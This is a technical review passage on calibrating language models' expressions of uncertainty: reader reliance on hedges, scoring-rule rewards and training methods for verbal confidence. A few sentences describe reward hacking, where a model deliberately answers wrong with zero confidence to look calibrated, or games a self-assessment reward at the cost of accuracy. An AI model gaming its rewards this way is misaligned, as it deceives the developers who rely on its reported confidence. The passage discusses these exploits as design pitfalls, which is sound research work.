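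In the medical experiment, "I'm not sure" made people less willing to use the system, but "It's not clear" did not. The first person may make a statement sound like a personal opinion. That would also fit *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024), which found the impersonal wording more convincing.

Gaertig and Simmons studied forecasts, so their results may not mean that chatbots can avoid a penalty from raters by replacing "I'm not sure" with probabilities and ranges. Nobody can know for certain how a future event will turn out, so an adviser who says "70% likely" may seem competent. But the capital of Mauritania is a settled fact, and "There is a 70% chance that it's Nouakchott" reveals that the speaker doesn't know it. People might penalize this answer as much as "I'm not sure". Developers could easily compare the two to learn whether a change of wording can make honest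 doubt more acceptable.

### The same words in other languages

Most of these studies used only English. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) compared English with French, German and Japanese. For each of these three languages, 45 bilingual people answered 30 trivia questions in English and 30 in the other language. As in the first test with Marvin, they saw only the opening of the reply and chose whether to rely on it.

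The researchers also had three models answer multiple-choice questions in each language with an epistemic marker. Here are the results for GPT-4o, the most accurate of the three:

| Language | People rely on answers with certainty markers | GPT-4o's answers with certainty markers that are wrong | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.6% |
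| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

Rathi and colleagues measure overreliance risk by multiplying readers' reliance by the model's error rate. This risk is nearly 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English. Reliance is 1.2 times as high and the error rate is 1.3 times as high, so readers account for the smaller part of the difference. In French and German, people relied on certainty markers less than in English, but the model made enough additional errors that the risk was still higher.

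The product also leaves out how often a model uses certainty markers. In English, 42% of GPT-4o's answers had strong markers, so readers would rely on a confident error in about 3.1% of all answers. In Japanese, 59% of its answers had hedges. If fewer than 27% had strong markers, Japanese readers would rely on fewer confident errors overall than English readers. However, readers also relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English, and a complete measure would include hedged errors.

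That difference in how people treat hedges is the most important result for preference training. Japanese speakers hedge routinely, so a hedge may convey less doubt, much as a habitual "I think" does in English. Training a model to hedge more in Japanese could then have little effect on how much readers rely on it. The evidence is limited because the study used only five hedges per language, and a single unusually mild one would noticeably shift the average. People may also read hedges more literally in a second language, though the French and German readers showed no such difference.

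Reliance also varied between studies. These bilingual readers relied on English certainty markers about 66% of the time, and Marvin's American readers did so nearly 90% of the time. Developers can't assume that a figure from one group of readers holds for another.

### Do raters choose what helps readers?

Raters slightly prefer plain answers to hedged ones. Training on this preference could do harm if the answers people prefer aren't the ones that help them most. In the medical experiment, people were least willing to use the version that led to the highest final accuracy. That version used first-person hedges, which raised accuracy by 9 points over no hedges and lowered willingness to use the system by a third of a point. If developers had picked a version by asking people which system they would use, they would have chosen the impersonal hedges and ranked the version without hedges above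 the one with first-person hedges.

This is only one experiment, with an AI that was wrong half the time, and being willing to use a system isn't the same as choosing between two answers. But there are good reasons to expect users and raters to respond differently to hedges. A rater usually chooses before learning whether an answer is right and isn't affected by the result. A user finds "I think" less satisfying right away and may have to do more work, but may later avoid an error because of it.

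Changing when raters judge answers might therefore help. In the October 2026 study, people said they trusted right and wrong answers almost equally at first, but the difference was very large after they learned the truth. The mock jurors also began to favor doubt that had been justified. So a developer could ask raters to choose between hedged and plain answers twice, before and after revealing the facts. If raters prefer the hedged version of a wrong answer only afterward, their original choices reflected missing information more than a settled dislike of doubt.

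A rater who knows that an answer was right may see any hedge on it as a fault, even if the model had good reason to be unsure. Judging many answers at the same level of confidence together would be fairer. Training could also reward a model for what readers do with its answers. Listener-based training does this with simulated readers, but it works only if they behave like real ones.

### A test with hedges on right answers

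A study that hedges only wrong answers can't measure the cost of unnecessary doubt, and one that hedges at random can't measure the benefit of good placement. A better test would give several groups the same answers from a system that is right 80% of the time and vary only the placement of the hedges:

| Group | Which answers have a hedge |
|---|---|
| No hedges | none |
| Random | 20% of answers, chosen at random |
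| Model's confidence | the 20% with the lowest intrinsic confidence |
| Perfect placement | the 20% that are wrong |

All three groups with hedges see the same number of them, so differences between these groups must come from placement. The group without hedges shows whether hedges also change how people treat plain answers. A further group without any AI would show how well people do alone. The hedges should have the same wording throughout, and the plain answers should be equally long.

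Participants should be able to look answers up, but checking should have a drawback, such as using time they could spend earning money on the next question. The researchers should record whether participants check, how long they take and what final answer they give, separating cases where the model was right from those where it was wrong. They should ask for trust ratings only at the end, because asking earlier could make participants more careful.

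Whether a hedge is worth its cost depends on how often hedged answers are wrong. Let q be the share of hedged answers that are wrong, k the chance that checking corrects an error, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer and c the cost of checking. If checking never turns a right answer into a wrong one, an extra check pays when

q × k × L > c

Suppose checking an answer takes one minute and corrects 80% of errors, and each correction saves ten minutes. Checking hedged answers then saves time overall if more than 12.5% of them are wrong. With a system that is wrong 20% of the time, random hedges would meet this threshold, but a notice telling people to check every answer would too. With a system that is wrong 5% of the time, random hedges would waste more time than they save, and hedges would break even only if at least 12.5% of the hedged answers were wrong.

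Such a study needs more people than most of the existing ones had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in reliance on right answers from 80% to 70%, each group would need about 290 independent responses. But one person's responses tend to resemble each other, so the total must be higher. If each person sees 50 answers, those in the random group will each see about eight hedged right answers. With a correlation of 0.2 between one person's responses, each group would then need nearly 90 people.

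Finally, separate raters should choose between the hedged and plain versions of each answer, as they would when producing preference data. The researchers could then check whether the version raters preferred also led readers to better decisions.

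## Training a numerical confidence and translating it into words

One way to train a model to hedge in the right places is to teach it to attach a number, such as 0.7, to what it says, and then use a separate step to turn the number into a phrase such as "probably". Numbers are easier to train than phrases because a program can compare them directly with whether the claims are true, or with how often repeated answers agree. The translation can also happen after preference training, so a reward model that penalizes "I think" never scores the hedging phrase.

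### Choosing a reward for the number

Training pushes a model's stated confidence, q, to 0 or 1 under the most obvious reward, in which the model gains q if its answer is right and loses q if it is wrong. Suppose an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right. The average reward is then 0.7q − 0.3q, or 0.4q, which is 0.28 if the model states 0.7 and 0.40 if it states 1.0. Training therefore pushes q up to 1.0, as it does for any answer with a better than even chance of being right. When the chance is worse than even, training pushes q down to 0.

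Penalizing the squared error fixes this. The model now loses (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. If p is the true chance of being right, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The model's stated number, q, doesn't affect p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so the average penalty is lowest when the model states p. When p is 0.7, the penalty averages 0.21 if the model states 0.7 and 0.30 if it states 1.0.

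Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule, meaning the expected penalty is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. The squared version is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. A logarithmic rule, with a penalty of −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, is also proper but penalizes confident errors much more heavily. A wrong answer given with a confidence of 0.99 receives a penalty of 4.6 under the logarithmic rule and 0.98 under the squared one.

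Researchers still propose rewards without this property. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) identifies two from the same year, one of which penalizes the absolute gap between the model's confidence and a smoothed measure of its accuracy. Training with such a reward may produce a calibrated model but doesn't guarantee it.

The same arithmetic works when the model can only choose among phrases. Suppose it has three, which readers take to mean 0.95, 0.7 and 0.4, and its answer has a 0.6 chance of being right:

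| Phrase is worth | Average squared penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.3625 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.28 |

With only three phrases available, a model whose confidence is 0.6 should choose the one worth 0.7. Its expected penalty is then only 0.01 higher than the 0.24 it would get for stating exactly 0.6. The expected squared penalty is always lowest for the phrase whose value is nearest the model's confidence, so the model should switch phrases at 0.55 and 0.825. With the linear reward, it would use the strongest phrase above 0.5 and the weakest below, and never the middle one.

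### Reward models that favor a high number

In ordinary preference training, the reward model scores a stated confidence as just another part of the text. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added confidence scores from 0 to 10 to pairs of chosen and rejected answers from a benchmark. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with a score of 7 to 10 over the one with 0 to 3, even if the answer was a rejected one. They thus penalized low numerical confidence, much as reward models penalize hedges in words.

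They then changed PPO, a common algorithm for the reinforcement-learning step, in two ways. PPO-M retrains the reward model. It sees every answer with both a high and a low confidence score, and learns to prefer the high score on chosen answers and the low score on rejected ones. PPO-C keeps the old reward model but removes the stated confidence before scoring the answer, then computes

reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

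where r is the score of the answer alone, the average is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. High confidence therefore pays when the answer is better than usual and costs when it is worse. Neither method needs an answer key, since "chosen" or "better than usual" stands in for "right".

But the PPO-C reward is linear in s. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of scoring 0.5 above the average and a 30% chance of scoring 0.5 below it. The adjustment then averages 0.4 × (s − 0.5), which is largest at s = 1 rather than at s = 0.7. PPO-M has a similar problem, because its reward model learns which of two confidence scores is better for an answer but doesn't learn that a 70% chance calls for a score of 0.7.

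The methods still reduced calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into groups by stated confidence. These are the results for Llama-3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, when it answered without reasoning first:

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right answer has higher confidence than wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
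| instruction tuning only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 59% |
| ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 58% |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 56% |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 58% |

PPO-C removed nearly three-quarters of the calibration error left by ordinary PPO, but the model's stated confidence was no more useful for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A model that answered 77% of these questions correctly would have no calibration error if it stated 77% confidence every time. So most of the improvement probably came from stating lower numbers overall, which makes a chatbot sound more modest without showing a reader which answers to check.

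Preference training can make a model state higher confidence and still improve its calibration, if the model also learns to answer more questions correctly. Leng and colleagues report that ordinary PPO made calibration worse than instruction tuning alone. In the table, calibration error did mostly rise for Mistral-7B, but for Llama-3-8B answering directly it fell on four of the six datasets, because accuracy rose more than confidence did.

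### Using the facts as the target

With an answer key, developers can use a proper scoring rule directly. Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, give the model a question and the answer it has already written, and train it to state a numerical confidence in that answer. They use reinforcement learning because it requires knowing only whether the answer was right. Ordinary fine-tuning would need an artificial confidence target for every example, since nobody can observe an answer's true chance of being right. Their reward is a logarithmic score, clipped to avoid an infinite penalty when the model states full confidence in a wrong answer.

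Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out a danger in rewarding calibration alone. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated. The design of *Rewarding Doubt* gives some protection, because the answer is fixed before the model chooses a number. If training rewards the answer and the number together, it also has to reward being right. Damani and colleagues therefore use

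reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer stated at 0.7 earns 0.91, and a wrong one stated at 0.7 earns −0.49. If the model states its true chance of being right, p, the reward averages p², so it should also pick the answer most likely to be right.

The logarithmic penalty, unless clipped, doesn't have this second property. The table shows the average reward when the model states its true chance:

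| Chance of being right | Squared penalty alone | Correctness and squared penalty | Correctness and logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0 (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, a model with an even chance of being right would earn a higher reward by giving an answer it knows is wrong. Damani and colleagues prove that their result extends to any proper scoring rule with bounded penalties, if the reward for correctness is large enough.

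The researchers tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open base model. The training set had 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the evidence. The model reasoned, answered, analyzed its uncertainty and then stated a confidence. The researchers also tested the model on six other datasets, including math and trivia.

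| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| the same, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| correctness and squared penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

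Unlike PPO-C, this training also made the number more informative. On the other datasets, the model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 68% of the time, compared with 50% (chance) after training on correctness alone. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from asking the model to analyze its uncertainty. That analysis reduced the error of the model trained only on correctness from just 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA, while the model trained with the squared penalty still had an error of only 0.09 when told to skip it.

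An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar material is still large. Damani and colleagues also found that, on such material, the trained model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers added up to more than 1, though the totals were closer to 1 than after ordinary training. For example, a model might give "Nouakchott" a confidence of 0.8 in one answer and "Nouadhibou" 0.6 in another, for a total of 1.4, although at most one can be the capital of Mauritania. Developers could check for this without an answer key.

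The ideal end point may also be difficult to reach. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that when a model is overconfident and its more confident answers are more often right, the update that most improves accuracy works against the one that most improves calibration. Making right answers more common also makes confident answers more common, which raises an average confidence that is already too high. This is consistent with the proof by Damani and colleagues, which describes the best outcome and not the steps toward it. Later work is still changing the training method. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, has the model state confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

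### Using repeated answers as the target

A model trained on correctness learns how often similar answers are right. To make its words match its intrinsic confidence, it has to be trained on how often its repeated answers to the same question agree. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (June 2026) trained four small open models on this target in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, then translated the models' numerical confidence into words. Some of the same researchers had earlier developed the MetaFaith prompts.

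Each model first learns to write a confidence score from 0.00 to 1.00 after every sentence. In the main stage, it writes 32 responses to each question. A larger model compares them to estimate how consistently the model makes each claim. For a response with n sentences, the reward for faithfulness is

1 − (1/n) × Σ(stated score − sampled confidence)²

Because sampled confidence is a fraction rather than a right-or-wrong outcome, the absolute gap would also be smallest at the right value if the estimate were exact. But in an early test on Llama 3.1 8B, the squared version raised average faithfulness from 0.60 to 0.65, while the absolute version lowered it to 0.57. Training also uses smaller rewards for correctness, factual calibration and proper formatting. Removing the reward for correctness lowered accuracy from 39% to 27% in another early test.

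#### Extra weight for accurate self-assessment

The new part of the method is a second question to the model. After it has written a response, the researchers ask how confident it is, from 0 to 1, that its stated scores match its true internal confidence. They compare its reply with the share of sentences whose scores were actually within 0.10 of the sampled confidence:

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

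Ordinary training of this type strengthens responses whose reward is above the average for the question and weakens the others. Liu and colleagues multiply the strengthening for above-average faithfulness by 1 + Z, so the model learns most from faithful responses that it also judged accurately.

For example, a response might make three claims about Nouakchott, with sampled confidences of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5, for which the model states 0.95, 0.5 and 0.55. The squared gaps average 0.015, so the faithfulness reward is 0.985. Two of the three scores are close enough to count. If the model predicts that this share will be 0.6, Z is almost 1 and the strengthening nearly doubles. If it predicts 0.1, Z is 0.68 and the strengthening grows by 68%.

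Liu and colleagues also use the model's own ratings to select its training questions. The model rates how well its wording matches its confidence on many trivia questions from PopQA, and they keep the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest.

#### From scores to hedges

To turn the scores into words, Liu and colleagues collected phrases that people had rated for confidence in two earlier studies and sorted them by average rating into bins 0.05 wide. A cheap language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then rewrites the whole response at once so that the hedges fit together. It is given the response, a description of the intended reader and, for each sentence, 20 phrases drawn at random from the bin that matches the sentence's score. Offering only five phrases lowered Llama's final faithfulness score from 0.82 to 0.77.

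#### Results

The table gives averages over ten datasets. The faithfulness score is a revised version of cMFG that puts the same number of responses at each confidence level so that no level is empty.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Qwen3-8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
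| fine-tuning on hedged answers | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| new training without self-assessment | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| new training with self-assessment | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| the same, translated into words | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

Much larger models scored lower on faithfulness even when prompted to be faithful, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.70 and GPT-5 at 0.61. A constant 0.5 can score 0.75, so the averages alone don't prove that the trained models' numbers track their confidence. But on PopQA, the trained models did about equally well at every level of confidence, which no constant number could do.

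Liu and colleagues say that self-assessment improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning. That figure comes from Qwen3-8B, for which ordinary training failed. The other three models each improved by 0.07, a useful but much smaller gain. Some of the improvement may come from reinforcing good responses more strongly, regardless of the self-assessment. Llama's score fell to 0.69 when the researchers multiplied by Z, which can only weaken the reinforcement, instead of 1 + Z. Multiplying the reinforcement for every above-average response by the same constant, such as 1.8, would show how much the self-assessment adds.

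The claim that the method generalizes from one dataset to ten also needs qualifying, because the preliminary stage, which teaches the format, used 200 examples from each of the ten test tasks, with sampled confidences already attached. Without that stage, Llama's score fell by only a few hundredths, but Qwen3-8B averaged about 0.69, little better than fine-tuning on hedged answers. Much of Qwen's apparent generalization may therefore depend on training on similar tasks.

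In the human evaluation, three graduate students who work with language models compared 120 pairs of response sets. They preferred the new method's wording to that of the fine-tuned models 98% of the time for variety, 98% for naturalness, 95% for helpfulness and 96% for suiting the context. The students agreed very closely, but the contrast was also very strong, as the fine-tuned models produced sentences such as "It is somewhat doubtful that sandy soil is the correct answer." The students were also told to judge how well each set communicated uncertainty. Preference training depends on how raters without such instructions compare a hedged answer with a plain one, and a hedged answer that beats an awkwardly hedged one could still lose to a plain answer.

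### Rewriting answers from an untrained model

The translation step can also work without training the language model. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that rewrites finished answers and represents each confidence phrase by a distribution of interpretations instead of a single number.

The distribution matters because disagreement among readers has a cost of its own. If readers take a phrase to mean different probabilities, the average squared penalty is

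p(1 − p) + (average reading − p)² + variance of the readings

For the ten readers who split between 5% and 50% on "possible", the variance is about 0.032. Even when their average reading is exactly right, the word gets the same penalty as one that everybody reads 0.18 too high.

Yeh and colleagues describe the readings with a Beta distribution, a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The mean is α / (α + β), and a larger α + β means closer agreement. The method has four steps:

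1. Estimate the confidence in an answer. The most successful way was to sample 20 answers, group those with the same meaning, and set α to the size of the largest group and β to the number of remaining answers.
2. Correct the mean with Platt scaling, a two-parameter logistic curve fitted to answers that the researchers have already marked right or wrong.
3. Look up the 30 phrases with the nearest means, then keep the five whose whole distributions are closest.
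4. Give those five phrases and the answer to another language model, which rewrites the answer.

If 14 of 20 answers give the same year when asked when Nouakchott became the capital, the estimate is Beta(14, 6), with a mean of 0.7. Suppose the model has been right only half the time in such cases. Platt scaling could then lower the mean to 0.5 while keeping α + β at 20, which gives Beta(10, 10). The rewriter would then receive phrases that suggest an even chance.

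For estimates from repeated answers, α + β is always the number of samples. Sampling 100 answers instead of 20 would make the curve much narrower, so the method would select phrases that readers agree on more closely, even though nothing about the readers had changed. The third step therefore compares two different kinds of spread, one that depends on the number of samples and one that reflects disagreement among readers. Choosing the phrase with the least disagreement among those whose mean matches the sample mean would follow more directly from the squared penalty.

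Yeh and colleagues tested five open models on three question sets. When they estimated confidence from repeated answers, rewriting reduced calibration error in the wording by 45% to 59%, depending on the dataset. It also reduced "faithfulness divergence" by 22% to 66%. This measures how much readers would have to revise their beliefs on learning whether the answer was right, with more weight when readers agreed closely. Because it depends on whether answers are correct, it isn't comparable with the faithfulness scores of Liu and colleagues.

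The lookup of phrases also helped. When the researchers gave the rewriter the corrected distribution and let it choose its own hedges, its wording followed the confidence estimate much less closely. But the same three language models stood in for human readers both in rating the phrases and in judging the rewritten answers. The researchers compared these models' judgments with human ratings, which offers some reassurance, but using the same models for both tasks gives the lookup an advantage it might not have with human readers.

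### What the two-step route makes easier, and where it fails

The main attraction is that developers can change the wording without retraining the model. A score of 0.6 could become "I think" for a student and a more formal phrase for a lawyer, and a developer could replace the English list of phrases with one rated by Japanese readers. If a new survey shows that people take "likely" to mean 0.8, developers only have to update the list. Separating the steps also makes failures easier to locate, because researchers can check the numbers before translating them into words.

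#### Poor confidence estimates

Expressing an inaccurate confidence score in different words doesn't make it accurate, and Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the confidence signal limits their method. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, two of their three signals reduced faithfulness divergence by only about 10% on average, and results varied between models by more than that.

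Estimating confidence from repeated answers is also less reliable for longer responses, because an answer that omits a claim counts as half a contradiction. If a model is highly confident that Nouakchott is on the Atlantic coast but mentions it in only 2 of 20 other answers, the sampled confidence is 0.55. Training would then teach the model to hedge this fact despite its high confidence.

Rewarding self-assessment carelessly can also corrupt the number. Liu and colleagues tried making Z a separate reward as well, but they warn that a model could earn this reward by stating bad scores and correctly predicting that they are bad. The best version with a separate reward had a faithfulness score of 0.83 but an accuracy of only 22%.

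#### The cost of sampling

The method of Yeh and colleagues needs 20 sampled answers for each user question when it uses their best signal. Liu and colleagues do most of the computation during training, when each run used six GPUs. Afterward, the model generates its scores as it writes, and the only extra step is one rewrite. This greatly reduces computation for a busy chatbot, but the scores may become less accurate if the developer trains the model further.

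#### A rewriter that changes the claims

The rewriter is instructed not to add, remove or alter facts, but a language model may not always comply. Liu and colleagues found the same accuracy before and after rewriting, which suggests that the main answer usually survives, but this comparison wouldn't reveal a lost detail. Yeh and colleagues used a model to check whether the rewritten answer followed from the original, and gave half credit when it neither followed from the original nor contradicted it. That is lenient for text that should differ only in its hedges, and checking each claim separately would be stricter.

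A rewriter can also follow its instructions and still change what an answer conveys. "My best guess is that it has 1.4 million inhabitants" and "It's unlikely that it has 1.4 million inhabitants" might both suit a score of 0.3, but only the first offers the figure as an answer. A list of phrases sorted by probability alone doesn't distinguish them. When one sentence makes two claims, such as that Nouakchott is the capital and that it has 1.4 million inhabitants, a single score can make both sound doubtful when only one is.

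The model that puts the numerical confidence into words is usually preference-trained itself. If it tends to soften or drop hedges, it will bring back the bias that the two-step method was supposed to avoid, so developers should compare the confidence its sentences convey with the scores it received.

#### Repeated phrases, or too many different ones

A system that always picks the nearest phrase will write "probably" after every score near 0.7, which becomes tiresome in a long answer. Liu and colleagues kept the choice of hedges out of reinforcement learning partly because such training tends to settle on a few outputs and faithfulness scores don't penalize repetition. Offering 20 phrases at a time solves the repetition problem.

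But variety may make the hedges harder to learn. The people who played Marvin's game quickly learned to use markers that consistently meant the same thing. Someone who sees "I believe", "my tentative understanding" and "I vaguely recall" has to work out whether they stand for different levels of confidence or are just variety. The graduate students strongly preferred the varied responses, but they judged only three at a time. Regular users, who see hundreds of answers, might do better with five or six phrases with fixed meanings, even if each answer sounds a little more mechanical. Developers could test this by showing two groups the same confidence scores, worded with a small fixed vocabulary for one group and a large varied one for the other. After a few weeks, they could measure which group better recognizes the answers it needs to check.

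## Training the wording directly

Developers can also train a model to hedge appropriately without using a second model to rewrite its answers. They can edit the preference data, fine-tune the model on answers that already have hedges in the right places, or reward it for the effect of its wording on a reader. Each method needs a way to decide which answers to hedge, and that choice largely determines what the model learns.

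### Changing the preference data

Besides swapping labels, Zhou and colleagues suggest adding preference examples with a wider range of markers, training raters to notice their own bias against uncertainty, and counting markers automatically to see whether these steps worked. They also suggest including more speech in the training text, such as podcasts and conversations. They didn't test any of these proposals.

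Adding hedges helps only if they are in the right answers. Suppose a model says Nouakchott every time researchers ask for Mauritania's capital. When they ask what year it became the capital, it says 1957 in half of its answers and other years in the rest. A developer writes one preference pair for each fact:

| Fact | Plain version | Hedged version |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The capital is Nouakchott | I think it's Nouakchott |
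| Unknown | It became the capital in 1957 | I think it was in 1957 |

Before training, the model hedges 10% of its answers about facts it knows and 40% of the rest. The table shows where the formula for the end point of preference training leads, with β = 0.1:

| Raters' choices | Known facts hedged | Unknown facts hedged |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 10% | 40% |
| hedged version wins 60% of all pairs | 86.5% | 97.5% |
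| plain version wins 60% of known pairs, hedged version wins 60% of unknown pairs | 0.2% | 97.5% |
| the same choices, but the reward model can't tell known from unknown | 2.2% | 11.8% |

If raters reward hedges everywhere, the model learns to hedge nearly everything, even the name of the capital. The third row shows the result a developer would want. The last row uses the same choices but assumes that 70% of the pairs are about known facts. Raters then prefer the hedged version in 46% of all pairs, and a reward model that can't distinguish the two kinds of fact trains the language model to hedge less on both. DPO may do better because it directly adjusts the language model, which has some information about its own confidence.

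Telling raters to welcome honest doubt could therefore produce the second row, because raters can't see which facts a model knows. Another method is to mark each answer right or wrong first, then choose the plain version of right answers and the hedged version of wrong ones, which sets the threshold for hedging at a 50% chance of being right. Among answers with a 70% chance of being right, the plain version is chosen in 70% of the pairs, and training with β = 0.1 almost eliminates the hedges, even though 30% of these answers are wrong. Counting each pair with a wrong answer four times would raise the threshold to 80%.

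Developers could also show raters the model's confidence, for example by noting that it gave this date in 10 of 20 attempts. But a program could use that count to choose the right version without a rater, and it could write the training examples too.

### Fine-tuning on hedged answers

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, describe two early attempts to train models to express uncertainty. In 2022, Sabrina Mielke and colleagues used a separate model to predict the probability that an answer was right, and the language model then added a marker of certainty or doubt to match. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Stephanie Lin and colleagues taught GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to math problems. They based each target confidence on the model's average accuracy for that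 type of problem, so easy and hard problems of the same type had the same target.

Chaudhry and colleagues gave each answer its own target:

1. Sample four answers to each question. Ask the model whether each answer is true or false, and use the probability it gives to "true" as its confidence.
2. Correct these scores with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve to answers already marked right or wrong. If answers with a score of 0.9 are right only 75% of the time, 0.9 becomes 0.75.
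3. Convert the corrected score into a phrase, using Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey of readers.
4. Put the phrase before, inside or after the answer, and fine-tune the model on the result. A cap on the number of examples at each level of confidence keeps common phrases from dominating.

The resulting Gemini 1.0 models used well-calibrated phrases on new questions from two trivia datasets. Calibration was best when the phrase came after the answer, perhaps because the model could then assess an answer it had already written. Because the training depends on good confidence estimates, Chaudhry and colleagues left out TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, on which the models' estimates were too poor even after correction.

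#### Hedges from repeated answers

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Bryan Eikema and colleagues base the hedges on the model's intrinsic confidence rather than on whether its answers are correct, so their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), needs questions but no answer key. The model answers each question ten times, and a small classifier checks each answer against the other nine. If five of the answers are 1957, each agrees with four of the other nine, which gives it a confidence of 0.44, and FUT translates that as "possible". If two are 1960, each has a confidence of 0.11, or "almost impossible".

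The model then trains on all ten answers with their hedges, including the wrong ones. 1957 still appears in half of the examples and 1960 in a fifth, so the model should learn to change its wording without changing how often it gives each date. Preparing hedged answers to 5,654 questions took 15 hours and fine-tuning took about 2.5 hours on a single GPU.

These are the results for OLMo2 13B, an open model:

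| Version | PopQA: faithfulness | PopQA: accuracy | Natural Questions: faithfulness | Natural Questions: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.52 | 23.6% | 0.53 | 44.7% |
| original, asked to express uncertainty | 0.58 | 24.9% | 0.60 | 48.0% |
| trained, hedge woven into the answer | 0.78 | 21.9% | 0.76 | 41.4% |
| trained, hedge added after the answer | 0.73 | 23.1% | 0.74 | 41.1% |

In this study, hedges within the answer worked better, whereas Chaudhry and colleagues had more success with hedges after it. The studies used different models and measures, so a developer should try both.

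This model's hedges carry information about its confidence, even though its faithfulness of 0.78 is only slightly above the 0.75 that a model could get by calling the odds "about even" every time. The model used all nine of its phrases, and if it had used them equally often but at random, it would have scored only about 0.63 across all levels of confidence.

Their wording is much less successful. On PopQA, the trained model described 54% of its own answers as "impossible" or "almost impossible". When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied that Bryan Elsley was unlikely to have done so. Someone who asks when Nouakchott became the capital and reads "It is almost impossible that it was in 1960" will take this as a denial rather than a weak guess. Replacing the phrases for the lowest confidence with ones like "My best guess is" should help, and Eikema and colleagues found that another set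 of phrases worked equally well for faithfulness.

Liu and colleagues also used FUT as the fine-tuning baseline for their own training method. Across their ten datasets, FUT improved faithfulness much less than their method did, and it lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17 points. The small losses on trivia questions therefore don't guarantee that a model will keep its other abilities. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a related method that sorts questions into five levels of uncertainty and has a stronger model, such as GPT-5, write an answer for each level. This could produce more natural sentences than a fixed list of phrases.

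### Rewarding the effect on a reader

A model can also sound confident without using any epistemic marker, for instance by adding details or a story about where it learned something. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, train a model on a simulated listener's reaction to the whole answer:

1. Mistral-7B, a small open model, answers 10,000 trivia questions ten times each, with instructions to express its confidence.
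2. A program removes the actual answer from each response, so that the listener can't use its own knowledge.
3. The listener, another copy of Mistral-7B, gives the probability that it would accept the response. Anything above the median, 0.66, counts as accepted.
4. An answer key shows which answers were right. A right answer that the listener accepts and a wrong one that it rejects are equally good. A right answer that it rejects is worse, and a wrong one that it accepts is worst.
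5. These rankings produce about 14,000 preference pairs for DPO.

On new questions, the listener gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one 74% of the time, up from 54% before training. DPO training based only on preferring right answers to wrong ones reached 58%, so the listener's reaction added useful information.

Five crowdworkers then judged answers to 100 trivia questions, which the researchers presented as coming from a teammate. After excluding questions the crowdworkers could answer themselves, these were the results:

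| Model | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 31 | 6 | 32 |
| trained with the listener | 30 | 7 | 17 |

The drop from 32 to 17 is large and statistically significant, but better hedges may explain only part of it. Training also raised the share of responses that gave no answer from 1% to 25% in the main test. At that rate, about 20 of the 78 responses in the human test would have contained no answer to accept. The original model did poorly on the questions the trained model declined, so the refusals were at least well placed.

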